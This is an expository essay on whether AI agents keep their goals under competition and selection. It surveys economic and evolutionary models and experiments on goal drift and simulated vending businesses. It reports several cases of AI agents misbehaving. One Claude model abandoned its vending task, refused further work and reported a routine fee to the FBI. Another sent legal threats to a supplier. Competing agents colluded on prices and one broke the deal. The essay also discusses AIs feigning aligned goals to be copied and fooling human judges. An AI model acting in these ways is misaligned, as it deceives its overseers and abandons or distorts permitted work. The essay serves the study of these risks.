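Replacing a leader is a special case of staff turnover. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people didn't age. Both could be right, since rivals may overthrow most dictators before old age ends their rule. In a regime secure enough to prevent that, the leader's death may be the main opportunity for change. A leader that didn't age would remove that opportunity, but rivals could still overthrow it.

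### Money from outside

The March of Dimes's leaders chose to change its course in 1958, but financial pressure led them to narrow its aims a few years later. Arthritis was a real problem, but people saw it as an unavoidable part of old age and didn't donate to fight it. A charity that depends on donors can pursue only causes they will fund, whatever its staff believe.

Even a digital agent that never dies and can copy itself needs electricity and hardware, and a thousand copies need a thousand times as much. If its customers or owners will pay for only part of what it wants to do, it has to concentrate on that part. It may still have the same final goal, and may return to the other work when it can afford to. The paperclip machine, for example, would go back to making paperclips after being paid to make staples for a year. In a human organisation, people who joined to do the paid work would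 gradually replace those who remembered the original purpose. An agent that didn't forget would not lose its purpose this way, unless its owners retrained it to do the paid work better.

Some organisations escape this pressure by living off an endowment. St Cross had land, so it didn't need to please donors. But a secure income makes it easier for someone in charge to take the money, since no donor will stop giving in protest.

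### New wording

In 1696 the master and residents of the Hospital of St Cross drew up a statement of its customs that let the master keep surplus income. Later masters relied on the statement for a century and a half before a court rejected it, and to do so the court had to go back to the hospital's original purpose. The March of Dimes openly reworded its mission from fighting polio to being a flexible force for health, then to preventing birth defects, and by 2007 its mission also covered premature birth and infant mortality. The last change was small, but a donor from 1938 might not have recognised the resulting mission.

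A digital agent can keep the exact wording of its goal and check it against backup copies, so nobody could add a clause unnoticed. This protects the goal only from people who aren't allowed to change it. The master of St Cross was in charge of the rules, and an AI's developers may likewise be entitled to update it.

Exact storage would also not solve Merton's problem. The officials who turned Balchen away applied the five-year rule exactly as written. An agent that preserved such a rule perfectly would keep making the same mistake for a million years, unless it also kept a record of the rule's purpose and cared more about that purpose than about the rule.

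### A changed world

The vaccine changed the foundation's situation more than any new employee or donor could have. Other inventions have changed what whole societies value. Forethought gives the example of farming, which brought large groups of people together and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Copying gives little protection against this, because every copy faces the same changed world. Forethought thinks the pressure would ease once all the major technologies had been invented, or once one group was so powerful that no invention could help its rivals catch up. Until then, an agent that never aged would live through far more of these changes than any person does.

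But an agent might respond to finishing its task differently from a charity. The foundation's leaders looked for another cause because they had never cared only about polio. If a machine's only final goal was to rid the United States of polio, success would give it no reason to take up birth defects, because it would value a baby's health only as far as it affected polio. The machine would be more likely to shut down, or to keep checking for remaining cases, as Bostrom's AI might keep counting its 32 paperclips.

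## Competition between agents with different goals

An agent could survive all these changes with its goal intact and still become unimportant because agents with other goals multiplied faster. Berglas's prediction that agents dedicated to survival will displace all others depends on the others losing out in this way.

### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed the conditions for evolution by natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich explain, individuals must differ from one another, some of the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring must inherit those differences. None of these conditions is specific to genes or living things, so they can apply to firms, languages or AIs.

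Selection can favor one goal over another only if agents' goals differ, affect how fast the agents reproduce, and are inherited. Suppose half the machines in a population make paperclips as well as copies of themselves, while the rest only copy themselves. If they all made paperclips, there would be no difference in goals for selection to act on. If making paperclips took no time or resources away from copying, both types would multiply equally fast. And if each new machine's goal were assigned at random with equal odds, the copiers' faster copying would have no lasting effect, because half of their offspring would make paperclips.

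Selection is also only one of the things that can change a population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, separates it from the others with an equation that George Price published in 1972. If *z* is how much of some trait an agent has, *f* is the number of copies it leaves and *f̄* is the average number, then from one generation to the next

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average change in *z* from parent to copy.

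The first term, a covariance, is negative when agents with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The second term weights each parent by the number of copies it leaves.

Suppose there are equal numbers of paperclip-makers and other machines. The paperclip-makers devote 10 percent of their resources to paperclips and leave 9 copies each, while the others devote nothing and leave 10. The average share devoted to paperclips starts at 5 percent. In the next generation, 9 of every 19 machines are paperclip-makers, so selection lowers the average to about 4.7 percent. But if the owners adjust each new paperclip-maker to devote 11 percent, the average rises to about 5.2 percent. The average share of resources devoted to a goal can therefore rise while selection works against it, if something else raises that share faster.

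Inheritance is more complicated for AIs that design their successors, because a successor may have little in common with its parent. In Harris's model, AIs propose their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. He shows that the population need not become fitter. If each AI designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, for example, fitness falls towards zero. He proves that fitness climbs to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" line of exact copies of itself. So selection works best on agents that can copy themselves faithfully, which are also the agents best able to keep their goals.

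### A race that takes 1,380 years

A paperclip-maker owns factories that would grow by 5 percent a year if it reinvested everything. Each year it turns 1 percent of its capital into paperclips, so it grows by only 4 percent. A rival that reinvests everything starts with a millionth as much capital. If *p* is the rival's starting size as a fraction of the paperclip-maker's, and *s* is the gap between their growth rates, the rival draws level after

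ln(1/*p*) / *s* = ln(1,000,000) / 0.01 ≈ 1,380 years.

The rival hardly matters for most of that time, since it takes about 920 years to reach 1 percent of the paperclip-maker's size. But 460 years after drawing level, it is a hundred times as large. A rival that began with a trillionth of the paperclip-maker's capital would need only twice as long to draw level.

A smaller handicap would change the timescale much more. If the paperclip-maker spent 1 percent of each year's growth instead of 1 percent of its capital, the gap in growth rates would be 0.05 percentage points and the rival would need about 27,600 years.

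The race could also be much shorter. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that several generations of AI could pass in minutes. If paperclip-makers leave 1 percent fewer copies than their rivals in each generation, the rivals match them in number after about 1,375 generations. At one generation a day, that takes less than four years. AIs might adapt faster still by passing on what they learn, a possibility that *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models. But copying software doesn't create more computers, so in a race this fast the rivals would mostly be taking over existing machines, whose owners might object.

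The paperclip-maker could keep its lead by waiting to make paperclips until there is no room left to expand. Until then, it would grow as fast as its rival and stay a million times larger. It would still have to store its goal, but that need not take much memory. If storage slowed its growth by one part in a billion, the rival would need about 276 billion years to catch up, 20 times the age of the universe.

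The repair methods described earlier could make a rival extremely unlikely to arise through a copying error, but they would not stop somebody else from building one.

A singleton could stop such a rival while it was still small. Suppose the singleton inspects its territory once a year and has a 1 percent chance of finding the rival each time. The rival needs 920 years to reach 1 percent of the singleton's size, and its chance of escaping notice for that long is about 1 in 10,000.

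### Why the winners might care only about growth

Robin Hanson thinks that evolution will eventually produce agents that want descendants and know that they want them. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that evolution already favours creatures that act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted as many descendants as possible. People manage this through a jumble of habits and desires that they don't fully understand. Hanson expects a single abstract goal to replace the jumble, because it would be easier to apply in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, a taste for sugar is useful where sweet food is scarce but harmful where it is plentiful. A creature that simply wanted descendants would know to eat less sugar when there was plenty of it.

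He thinks this also applies to AIs, and under almost any political system. If a world government decided who could reproduce, evolution would favour those who were good at influencing it. He also doesn't think people can escape this by spreading a cause they believe in. For example, someone might persuade the whole world to use more purple, but if the habits that made her a good campaigner are dying out, the use of purple will eventually decline too.

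Hanson thinks the only way out is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would require a strong government over the whole civilisation and would work only until the civilisation met aliens. He also fears that the civilisation would slowly rot. He allows that maximising reproduction may also serve some other set of values in some stable situations, but doubts that these would last.

Nick Land, who holds that goals converge on intelligence, thinks that drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources start as means and become ends in themselves. Animals do seem to fit the pattern, since they want food and sex for their own sake. But people can satisfy these desires without the reproduction they once served, as they do when they use contraception. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which builds on Land's work, cites birth control, monasteries and abstract mathematics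 as evidence that human goals have outgrown what evolution selected for. That evidence is as much a reason to doubt that an intelligent agent would keep pursuing survival as to doubt that it would keep making paperclips.

The essay mainly argues that keeping a fixed goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. A paperclip-maker that learns new physics has to work out again what counts as a paperclip, and it has to reject changes that would make its motives more adaptive. The essay concedes that it could study science and collect computers for the sake of paperclips, but predicts that an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would cope better with surprises and eventually outcompete the paperclip-maker, because it wouldn't have to preserve a fixed goal.

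Translating the goal may not be much of a burden, however. Suppose it takes 1,000 computers, however large the agent is. An agent with 100,000 computers would use 1 percent of them, but one with 100 billion would use only a hundred-millionth. The rival would also have some translating to do. It would have to decide whether a new design that solves harder puzzles but plans less well is an improvement, if it values intelligence, or whether being replaced by a copy counts as surviving, if it values survival.

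The essay treats the singleton as the strongest objection to its view. It answers that an agent that had defeated every rival would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. That seems right, but a paperclip-making singleton would have the same reasons to stay intelligent, and it wouldn't have to value intelligence for its own sake.

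The commenter who brought up ants had another reason to doubt that the cleverest agents would win. Small programs can copy themselves using almost no resources, and can steal useful parts from competitors more reliably than animals can borrow genes. The reply was that people could, if necessary, change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Another commenter noted that today's capable models are often bad at managing other AIs. A very intelligent AI might also struggle to get simpler ones to follow its goals, so dull and dangerous AIs could be around for a long time. A third commenter thought the essay showed only that extremely powerful agents won't have extremely dull goals, and that this has no implications for making AI safe. The essay doesn't claim that the winners would be kind to people.

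Hendrycks is more concerned with what companies will do. He imagines them giving their AIs goals along with limits, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company might change this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, plus whatever crimes it can get away with. Even if only five crimes a year are worth committing, the company gains an advantage. Other companies then copy the more successful AI, and the limits weaken across the industry. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

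Hendrycks also expects many of these AIs to protect themselves, but for instrumental reasons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it gains influence at people's expense, even if it doesn't know what a person is. An AI that cared only about paperclips could be selfish in this sense. Hendrycks could therefore be right about the danger even if Berglas is wrong about what the winners will want.

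### Planning as a substitute for wanting to survive

An agent that plans well enough can do whatever a survival-seeker would do, for the sake of some other goal. Most animals lack the foresight to see why survival matters, so they had to evolve desires that lead to it. A squirrel, for example, buries nuts in autumn because it has an urge to. It wouldn't need the urge if it could plan like a farmer, who stores grain because she expects to be hungry in winter.

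In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, an agent with good values can copy a paperclip-maker's strategy exactly until the competition is over, and then use what it has won to make people happy.

Human organisations are bad at postponing their goals in order to grow. A charity that planned to put all its income into fundraising for the next fifty years would have trouble keeping its staff, whereas a company whose final goal is expansion can expand without postponing anything. That may be why expansion so often looks like a final goal in successful organisations. An AI that could keep to a plan for centuries wouldn't have the charity's problem.

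If agents can plan, competition should favour the patient ones. Suppose two funds start out equal, but one spends more of its income and grows by 1 percent a year, while the other spends less and grows by 4 percent. After 200 years, the patient fund is about 350 times as large. This result doesn't depend on whether the patient fund is saving for hospitals or paperclips.

Some goals, though, can't be postponed until the expansion is over. An AI that looks after people has to feed them during the race. But this may be only a small disadvantage. Suppose their needs take up 1 percent of the AI's capital in the first year and stay the same size afterwards, while the capital would otherwise grow by 5 percent a year. This spending soon becomes a tiny fraction of the AI's capital. In the long run the AI has 20 percent less capital than it would have had otherwise, and a rival that started with a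 millionth of its capital and grows at the same 5 percent never catches up. The AI would lose the race only if its spending on people kept growing along with its capital, for example because it kept creating new people to look after.

An agent that waits forever gets nothing, so at some point it must be safe for the agent to use its resources. The expansion of the universe may provide such a point, because it puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. This limits how far anyone can spread and how much a small handicap can matter. If carrying a goal slowed a spacecraft by one part in a trillion, the spacecraft would arrive less than four days late after a journey of ten billion years.

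### Different motives that produce the same behaviour

In AI training, developers can reward what a network does but can't directly reward its reasons for doing it. Some AI researchers therefore think of training as selection among possible motives according to the behaviour they lead to, a view they call the behavioural selection model. Motives that lead to the same behaviour in training survive equally well.

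Suppose developers train an AI to fix bugs in software. It might learn to do so because it wants the software to work, because it wants a high score, or because it wants to make paperclips and expects the developers to release only an AI that fixes bugs. If it would fix 95 percent of the bugs in each case, training can't favour one motive over another based on the scores. The AI may end up with whichever motive training was most likely to produce in the first place.

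Small differences in performance can lead selection to favor one agent over others that otherwise perform equally well. The paperclip-maker has to remember why fixing bugs serves its plan, and might occasionally get this wrong. But if it loses only one success in 10,000 this way, it would take about 6,900 rounds of selection to halve its share relative to the others. Selection would distinguish between the motives much faster after release, when the paperclip-maker no longer had a reason to fix bugs.

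*On Evolved Values* notes that evolution only requires creatures to act as if they wanted descendants, and only in the environments where they evolved. A patient agent whose goal is to make paperclips would meet that condition as long as it had room to expand. While it did, it would behave like an agent whose goal is to survive, so neither would have an advantage. Hanson expects the desire for descendants to win because it is simpler than a jumble of habits, but an agent that plans everything around paperclips also has a simple goal.

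### When copying a rival's strategy doesn't work

Carlsmith suspects that the strategy-stealing assumption is false in important ways. He thinks the harder case is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible, and so has no reason to agree to slow down. He is less worried about races that everyone would like to call off. Two agents wasting resources on weapons that neither wants can both gain by agreeing to stop, and better technology may make such agreements easier to enforce.

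A locust might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. A patient agent would do the same if the extra speed gained it more than one additional galaxy on average. If the speed gained only half a galaxy, only the locust would do it, perhaps taking territory the patient agent would otherwise have reached. How much the patient agent loses depends on how often agents can gain speed by burning more than the speed is worth, which nobody knows.

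An agent that stops competing to enjoy what it has won could also be in danger. If attack is easier than defence in space, an agent that turns its weapons factories into homes may lose the homes as well. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage, but he doesn't share their confidence. A commenter on his talk put the chance of a defensive advantage at perhaps 80 percent and concluded that ignoring the problem would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. These numbers are guesses, but much depends on whether attack is easier than defence, which is a question of military engineering that has little to do with values.

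An agent with moral values may also face problems that a paperclip-maker would not. It might refuse to lie as its rivals do, or the most effective strategy might cause so much suffering that winning would not be worth it. If it wants to protect human beings, its enemies can threaten them.

Agents that don't care what their successors want have another advantage. Suppose a reckless AI designs a successor twice as capable every 12 months, while a cautious one takes an extra month each time to check that the successor has kept its goal. After 130 years, the reckless line has doubled its capability 130 times and the cautious line 120 times, so the reckless line is about a thousand times as capable. But if the cautious AI can start designing the next successor while it is still checking the last one, it stays only a month behind and about 6 percent less capable. The cautious line would also catch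 up if designs eventually stopped improving, provided it survived until then.

Harris describes a related effect that biologists call the survival of the flattest. Suppose agents with a demanding goal make 10 copies each, but half of the copies are too damaged to reproduce. Agents with a more forgiving goal make only 7 copies each, but 90 percent of them work. The forgiving agents spread faster because they average 6.3 working copies each, compared with 5 for the demanding agents. Experiments on viruses have confirmed the effect. The mathematical version assumes that mutations are equally likely in either direction, so Harris doesn't expect it to apply directly to AIs that redesign themselves. A demanding agent could also avoid the effect by repairing its copies.

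The reckless AI doesn't get what it originally wanted either. If it started out wanting paperclips, its much more capable descendants may want something else. This kind of competition favours agents that don't care what goals their successors have, and their advantage is greatest when there are new designs to try and new territory to claim. Once those run out, an agent gains less by rushing, and one that reproduces its goal accurately can keep its share.

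Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locusts. He finds this frightening, because whoever enforced the limits would need enormous power and might use it to stop all growth and experiment. He also warns against assuming a single ranking of competitors, since the winner can depend on the environment. For example, a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land.

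### When people decide which AIs to copy

Dog breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs. Breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions, as life in the wild does, but it favors different traits. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks overlooks this difference. He argues that AIs will undergo natural selection, using a definition broad enough to include breeding, but his prediction that they will become selfish holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners.

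When Boudry and Friederich wrote, people decided which AIs to develop, copy and release, so GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. They therefore compare AIs to domesticated animals, but add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. They say AIs that began to copy themselves without supervision would have "gone feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition between feral AIs would be dangerous. Even then, intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance.

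Competition between companies need not favour dangerous products. Air travel became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, helped by strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. But breeders improved crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although they accidentally produced some poisonous potatoes.

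Users may never find out that an AI has misled them, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide. In Harris's model, people control which AIs multiply, yet deception can still spread. Suppose human judges give an honest AI a score of 80. Another AI deserves only 75 but fools the judges into adding 15 points, so it scores 90 and gets more computing power than the honest one. Harris proves that if deception adds to fitness, evolution will favour both real ability and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would help with tasks such as proving theorems, but it is harder to write an objective test for whether an AI cares about people.

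Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They object that this assumes the AI is already selfish, and that nobody had given a good reason to expect selfishness to build up unnoticed over many generations. But an AI doesn't have to be selfish to hide something. A paperclip-maker could pretend to want what its developers want so that they will copy it, because more copies will make more paperclips. Harris's later model also shows how deception could build up gradually, without assuming that any AI intends to deceive.

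Selection can favour AIs that help people even when no one is deliberately selecting for helpfulness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) compares aligned AIs, which spend some of their resources on serving people, with self-directed ones, which spend everything on copying themselves. It reports that selection can favour a mixture of the two, because it grows faster in the long run than either type alone.

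A simplified example shows how this could happen. Good and bad years alternate. In a good year, each self-directed AI leaves three copies and each aligned AI leaves one. In a bad year, people rescue only the AIs that helped them, so each aligned AI leaves one copy and each self-directed AI leaves none. A purely self-directed lineage dies out in the first bad year, and a purely aligned one never grows. But a lineage that makes three-quarters of its members aligned every year grows by half in a good year and shrinks by a quarter in a bad one, so it grows by 12.5 percent every two years.

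In the example, this works only if people can tell which AIs helped them. If they rescued AIs at random, the aligned ones would give up something to help and get nothing extra in return. Similarly, the paper reports that when targeting falls below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all.

### When each side is right

The race gives a rough test of when a goal will lose out. A rival that starts at a fraction *p* of the goal-holder's size overtakes it within *T* years if

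*s* × *T* > ln(1/*p*),

where *s* is the growth that the goal costs each year. If the rival starts at one in a million and the race lasts a thousand years, the goal has to cost about 1.4 percentage points of growth a year. If the race lasts only a century, it has to cost about 14 points, and few goals are that expensive unless the agent insists on achieving them immediately.

Hanson and Land have the stronger case if the competition has no foreseeable end, new kinds of rival keep appearing and nobody can keep them out. Waiting then doesn't help, because it is never safe to stop competing. They would also be right about agents that can't plan far ahead, since such agents must directly want whatever helps them grow. And if checking successors always slows an agent down, even a patient one will fall behind rivals that don't check theirs.

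Their critics are right if agents can plan, copy their goals accurately and expect the expansion to end, and if defence afterwards takes few enough resources that the agents can use what they have gained. Competition would then favour patient agents, which could have almost any goal. A singleton could protect its goal without waiting for the expansion to end, as long as it found new rivals early and kept its own parts from competing with one another.

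While people still decide which AIs to copy, the outcome of competition between AIs depends mainly on what people reward and how well they can check for it. Honesty would be an advantage if buyers could recognise an honest AI and paid more for it. If they couldn't tell it from a good imitation, the imitation would sell just as well and might cost less to make.

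## How well language-model agents keep their goals over long runs

Experiments on AI agents cover much shorter periods than the centuries discussed so far. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and carries it out, for example by sending an email or buying shares. Researchers usually state a goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, and check whether the agent still follows that goal later in the run. A simulated run may take only hours but represent months or years.

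Unlike the paperclip machine, which makes paperclips for their own sake, a model may try to raise a fund's profits only because training has made it follow instructions. Profit is then at most an instrumental goal, and the model could stop pursuing it without any change in its final goals. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how reliably agents carry out long jobs than of how stable their final goals are.

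### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each step represented three months. The agent received a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it could look up each company's carbon emissions. Its goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. The fastest-growing companies were heavy polluters, so the two goals conflicted.

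The agent then came under pressure to pursue the other goal. If its job was to cut emissions, it might read that rival funds were earning more since dropping their environmental rules, or get an email from a pension fund whose retirees were losing money. If it gave in, it saw articles praising the fund's new direction. Colleagues also distracted it with unrelated technical questions. None of the messages told it to change its goal. Appeals to help someone, such as the retirees, swayed it more than blunt demands did.

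Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing the agent's investments with and without this pressure. If the agent put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2 out of a possible 1.

The experiments covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each setting. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Drift fell sharply for every model when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's only one and that it should completely ignore the other goal.

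Since a few extra sentences made so much difference, some of the drift probably came from how the agents interpreted their instructions. A human manager hired to maximise profits who got many angry letters about pollution might reasonably conclude that her employers would want her to reconsider. It's unclear why agents drifted more from profit than from low emissions. The models may have preferred low emissions, or the messages in favour of them may have been more persuasive.

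A harder test gave the agent an instrumental goal first. The instructions in its system prompt were to minimise emissions, but to begin by maximising profits until the fund reached $5 billion, so that it could make bigger environmental investments. The agent had to notice on its own when the fund passed the target, then sell the polluting companies and buy clean ones. An agent that kept maximising profits after that point would have treated a means as an end, like the organisations in the section on goal displacement.

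The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps. The longest version took about 91,000 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word), and some runs went past 100,000. All the agents drifted more after longer profit phases, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted much less. In 240 runs it never scored above zero for drift in its new investments, but in the hardest conditions it left a few of the old stocks unsold. The other models were also more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

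To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction didn't explain the drift. The researchers then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text. The models that had drifted most in the original test also tended to drift in this one.

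This suggests that a model increasingly imitates its own earlier behaviour as the record of it grows. After 32 quarters of buying polluters, the obvious way to continue is to buy more. But most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

This study concerns a change of goal, one of the three ways an agent can fail to last. The agents faced no threat of shutdown and no rival that could replace them. Error correction would not have helped, because the goal in their system prompt stayed intact throughout each run and they still acted on something else.

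### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a more explicit prompt. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without "thinking" (reasoning at length before answering). Their drift score is the share of money in the wrong stocks, so an agent that drifts for a while can return to a score of zero.

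Under direct pressure to abandon the goal of profit, all seven newer models showed zero or almost zero drift over 30 quarters, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the full history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it manage the fund for ten more quarters. They did the same with runs in which GPT-4o mini had started with an instrumental goal and should since have switched to pursuing profit.

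| Test | Models that consistently followed the goal or returned to it |
|---|---|
| Direct pressure for 30 quarters | All seven |
| Taking over after 30 quarters of pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Taking over after a 16-quarter instrumental phase | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) |
| Taking over after a 32-quarter instrumental phase | GPT-5.1 |

The other models failed in different ways. After the 30 quarters of pressure, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued GPT-4o mini's drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. After the 32-quarter phase, most models invested new money for profit but kept the old environmental stocks. In a similar run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B noted that some of its stocks were doing badly but kept them because nobody had explicitly told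 it to sell.

Suppose an agent takes over a fund with $100 million in the wrong stocks and receives another $10 million each quarter. If it invests all the new money correctly but never sells anything, half the fund will still be in the wrong stocks after ten quarters. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to reallocate the whole fund. But it looks more like an unfinished task than a change of goal, since the agent can state the goal and follows it when investing new money.

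These results suggest that a more capable successor may not correct an earlier agent's mistakes. The successor receives an exact copy of the goal, but it also receives a record of its predecessor's behaviour and may imitate it. Random errors could therefore build up over generations even if each new agent was better than the last. GPT-5.1's results show that a successor can avoid this, at least in this simulation, by giving the written goal priority over the record.

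In another test, each model managed the fund for profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too. The standard version of Sonnet and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit.

The models that kept the old goal were probably continuing a pattern rather than protecting the goal. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect an agent that really wanted profit to defend that goal, but the models that switched didn't. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that its portfolio was full of polluters and concluded that it had been doing the opposite of its job, as though the new goal had been its goal all along.

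How closely a model followed its system prompt in general did not reliably predict whether it would drift. When the system prompt set a goal of profit and the next message set a goal of low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet was among the models most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the later message, although they had resisted indirect pressure well.

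Menon and colleagues also built a simulation of a hospital emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were, while reports of deaths and complaints pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but Qwen3-235B did not, and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully in one of the two takeover tests. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain why results differed between the two simulations, but each test had only five runs. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted here, so a low drift score shows obedience to an instruction and is little evidence of good values.

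### Running a vending machine

An agent can also keep its goal but become unable to pursue it. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the model could see only the latest 30,000 and had to keep notes on anything older.

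Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had at least one run that went badly wrong.

The trouble usually started with a small mistake, such as trying to stock the machine on the morning of a delivery, before the goods had arrived. In one run, instead of checking again that afternoon, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had cheated it and sent daily threats of legal action, eventually giving the supplier one second to respond.

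These runs most closely resemble the loss of the agent, because the business stopped operating even though the software was still running. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly came to believe that its original goal was impossible, but it did not take up a new one.

Backlund and Petersson found almost no relationship between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped (a correlation of 0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Much of the breakdown in sales could instead come from a hazard like those in the section on ruin, with each day bringing a small chance of a misunderstanding that the agent never recovers from.

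When Backlund and Petersson removed the threat of bankruptcy by cutting the daily fee to zero, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. An agent pursuing profit for its own sake would have had the same reason to sell drinks with or without the fee.

A later version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in that year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

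In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the agents could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That is about 18 percent of the estimate for a human operator, but the estimate is for a machine without these competitors, so the comparison may be unfair to the agents.

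Of these experiments, this competition comes closest to a case of agents being replaced by others. But selection requires successful agents to become more numerous, and here each agent ran only one machine, so success could only make it richer than its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol's broken agreement does illustrate how hard it is to limit competition by consent.

Agents have also run real vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could message them with requests. Futurism reported that an agent was given $1,000 to run a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, with a second agent as its chief executive. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. Claude Opus 4.6 later did much better over a simulated year, though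 the simulation was probably easier than serving journalists in a real office.

An agent running a simulated business may do badly because it lost sight of its goal or just because it negotiated poorly, and profit alone can't show why. *AutoVend* (2026), one of at least six business simulations for AI agents to appear that year, addresses this by tracking how performance at individual sites changes over time and as the business grows.

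### Whether longer reasoning makes mistakes more random

The vending agents' strange behaviour raises the question of whether AI agents typically fail by pursuing the wrong goal consistently or by acting at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

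Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose a thermometer reads 3 degrees too high half the time and 1 degree too high the other half. Its average reading is 2 degrees too high, so its squared bias is 4, its variance is 1 and its total error is 5. A second thermometer reads 3 degrees too high half the time and 1 degree too low the other half. Its total error is also 5, but its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 20 percent for the first thermometer and 80 percent for the second.

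Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On all of these, errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more random than its shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

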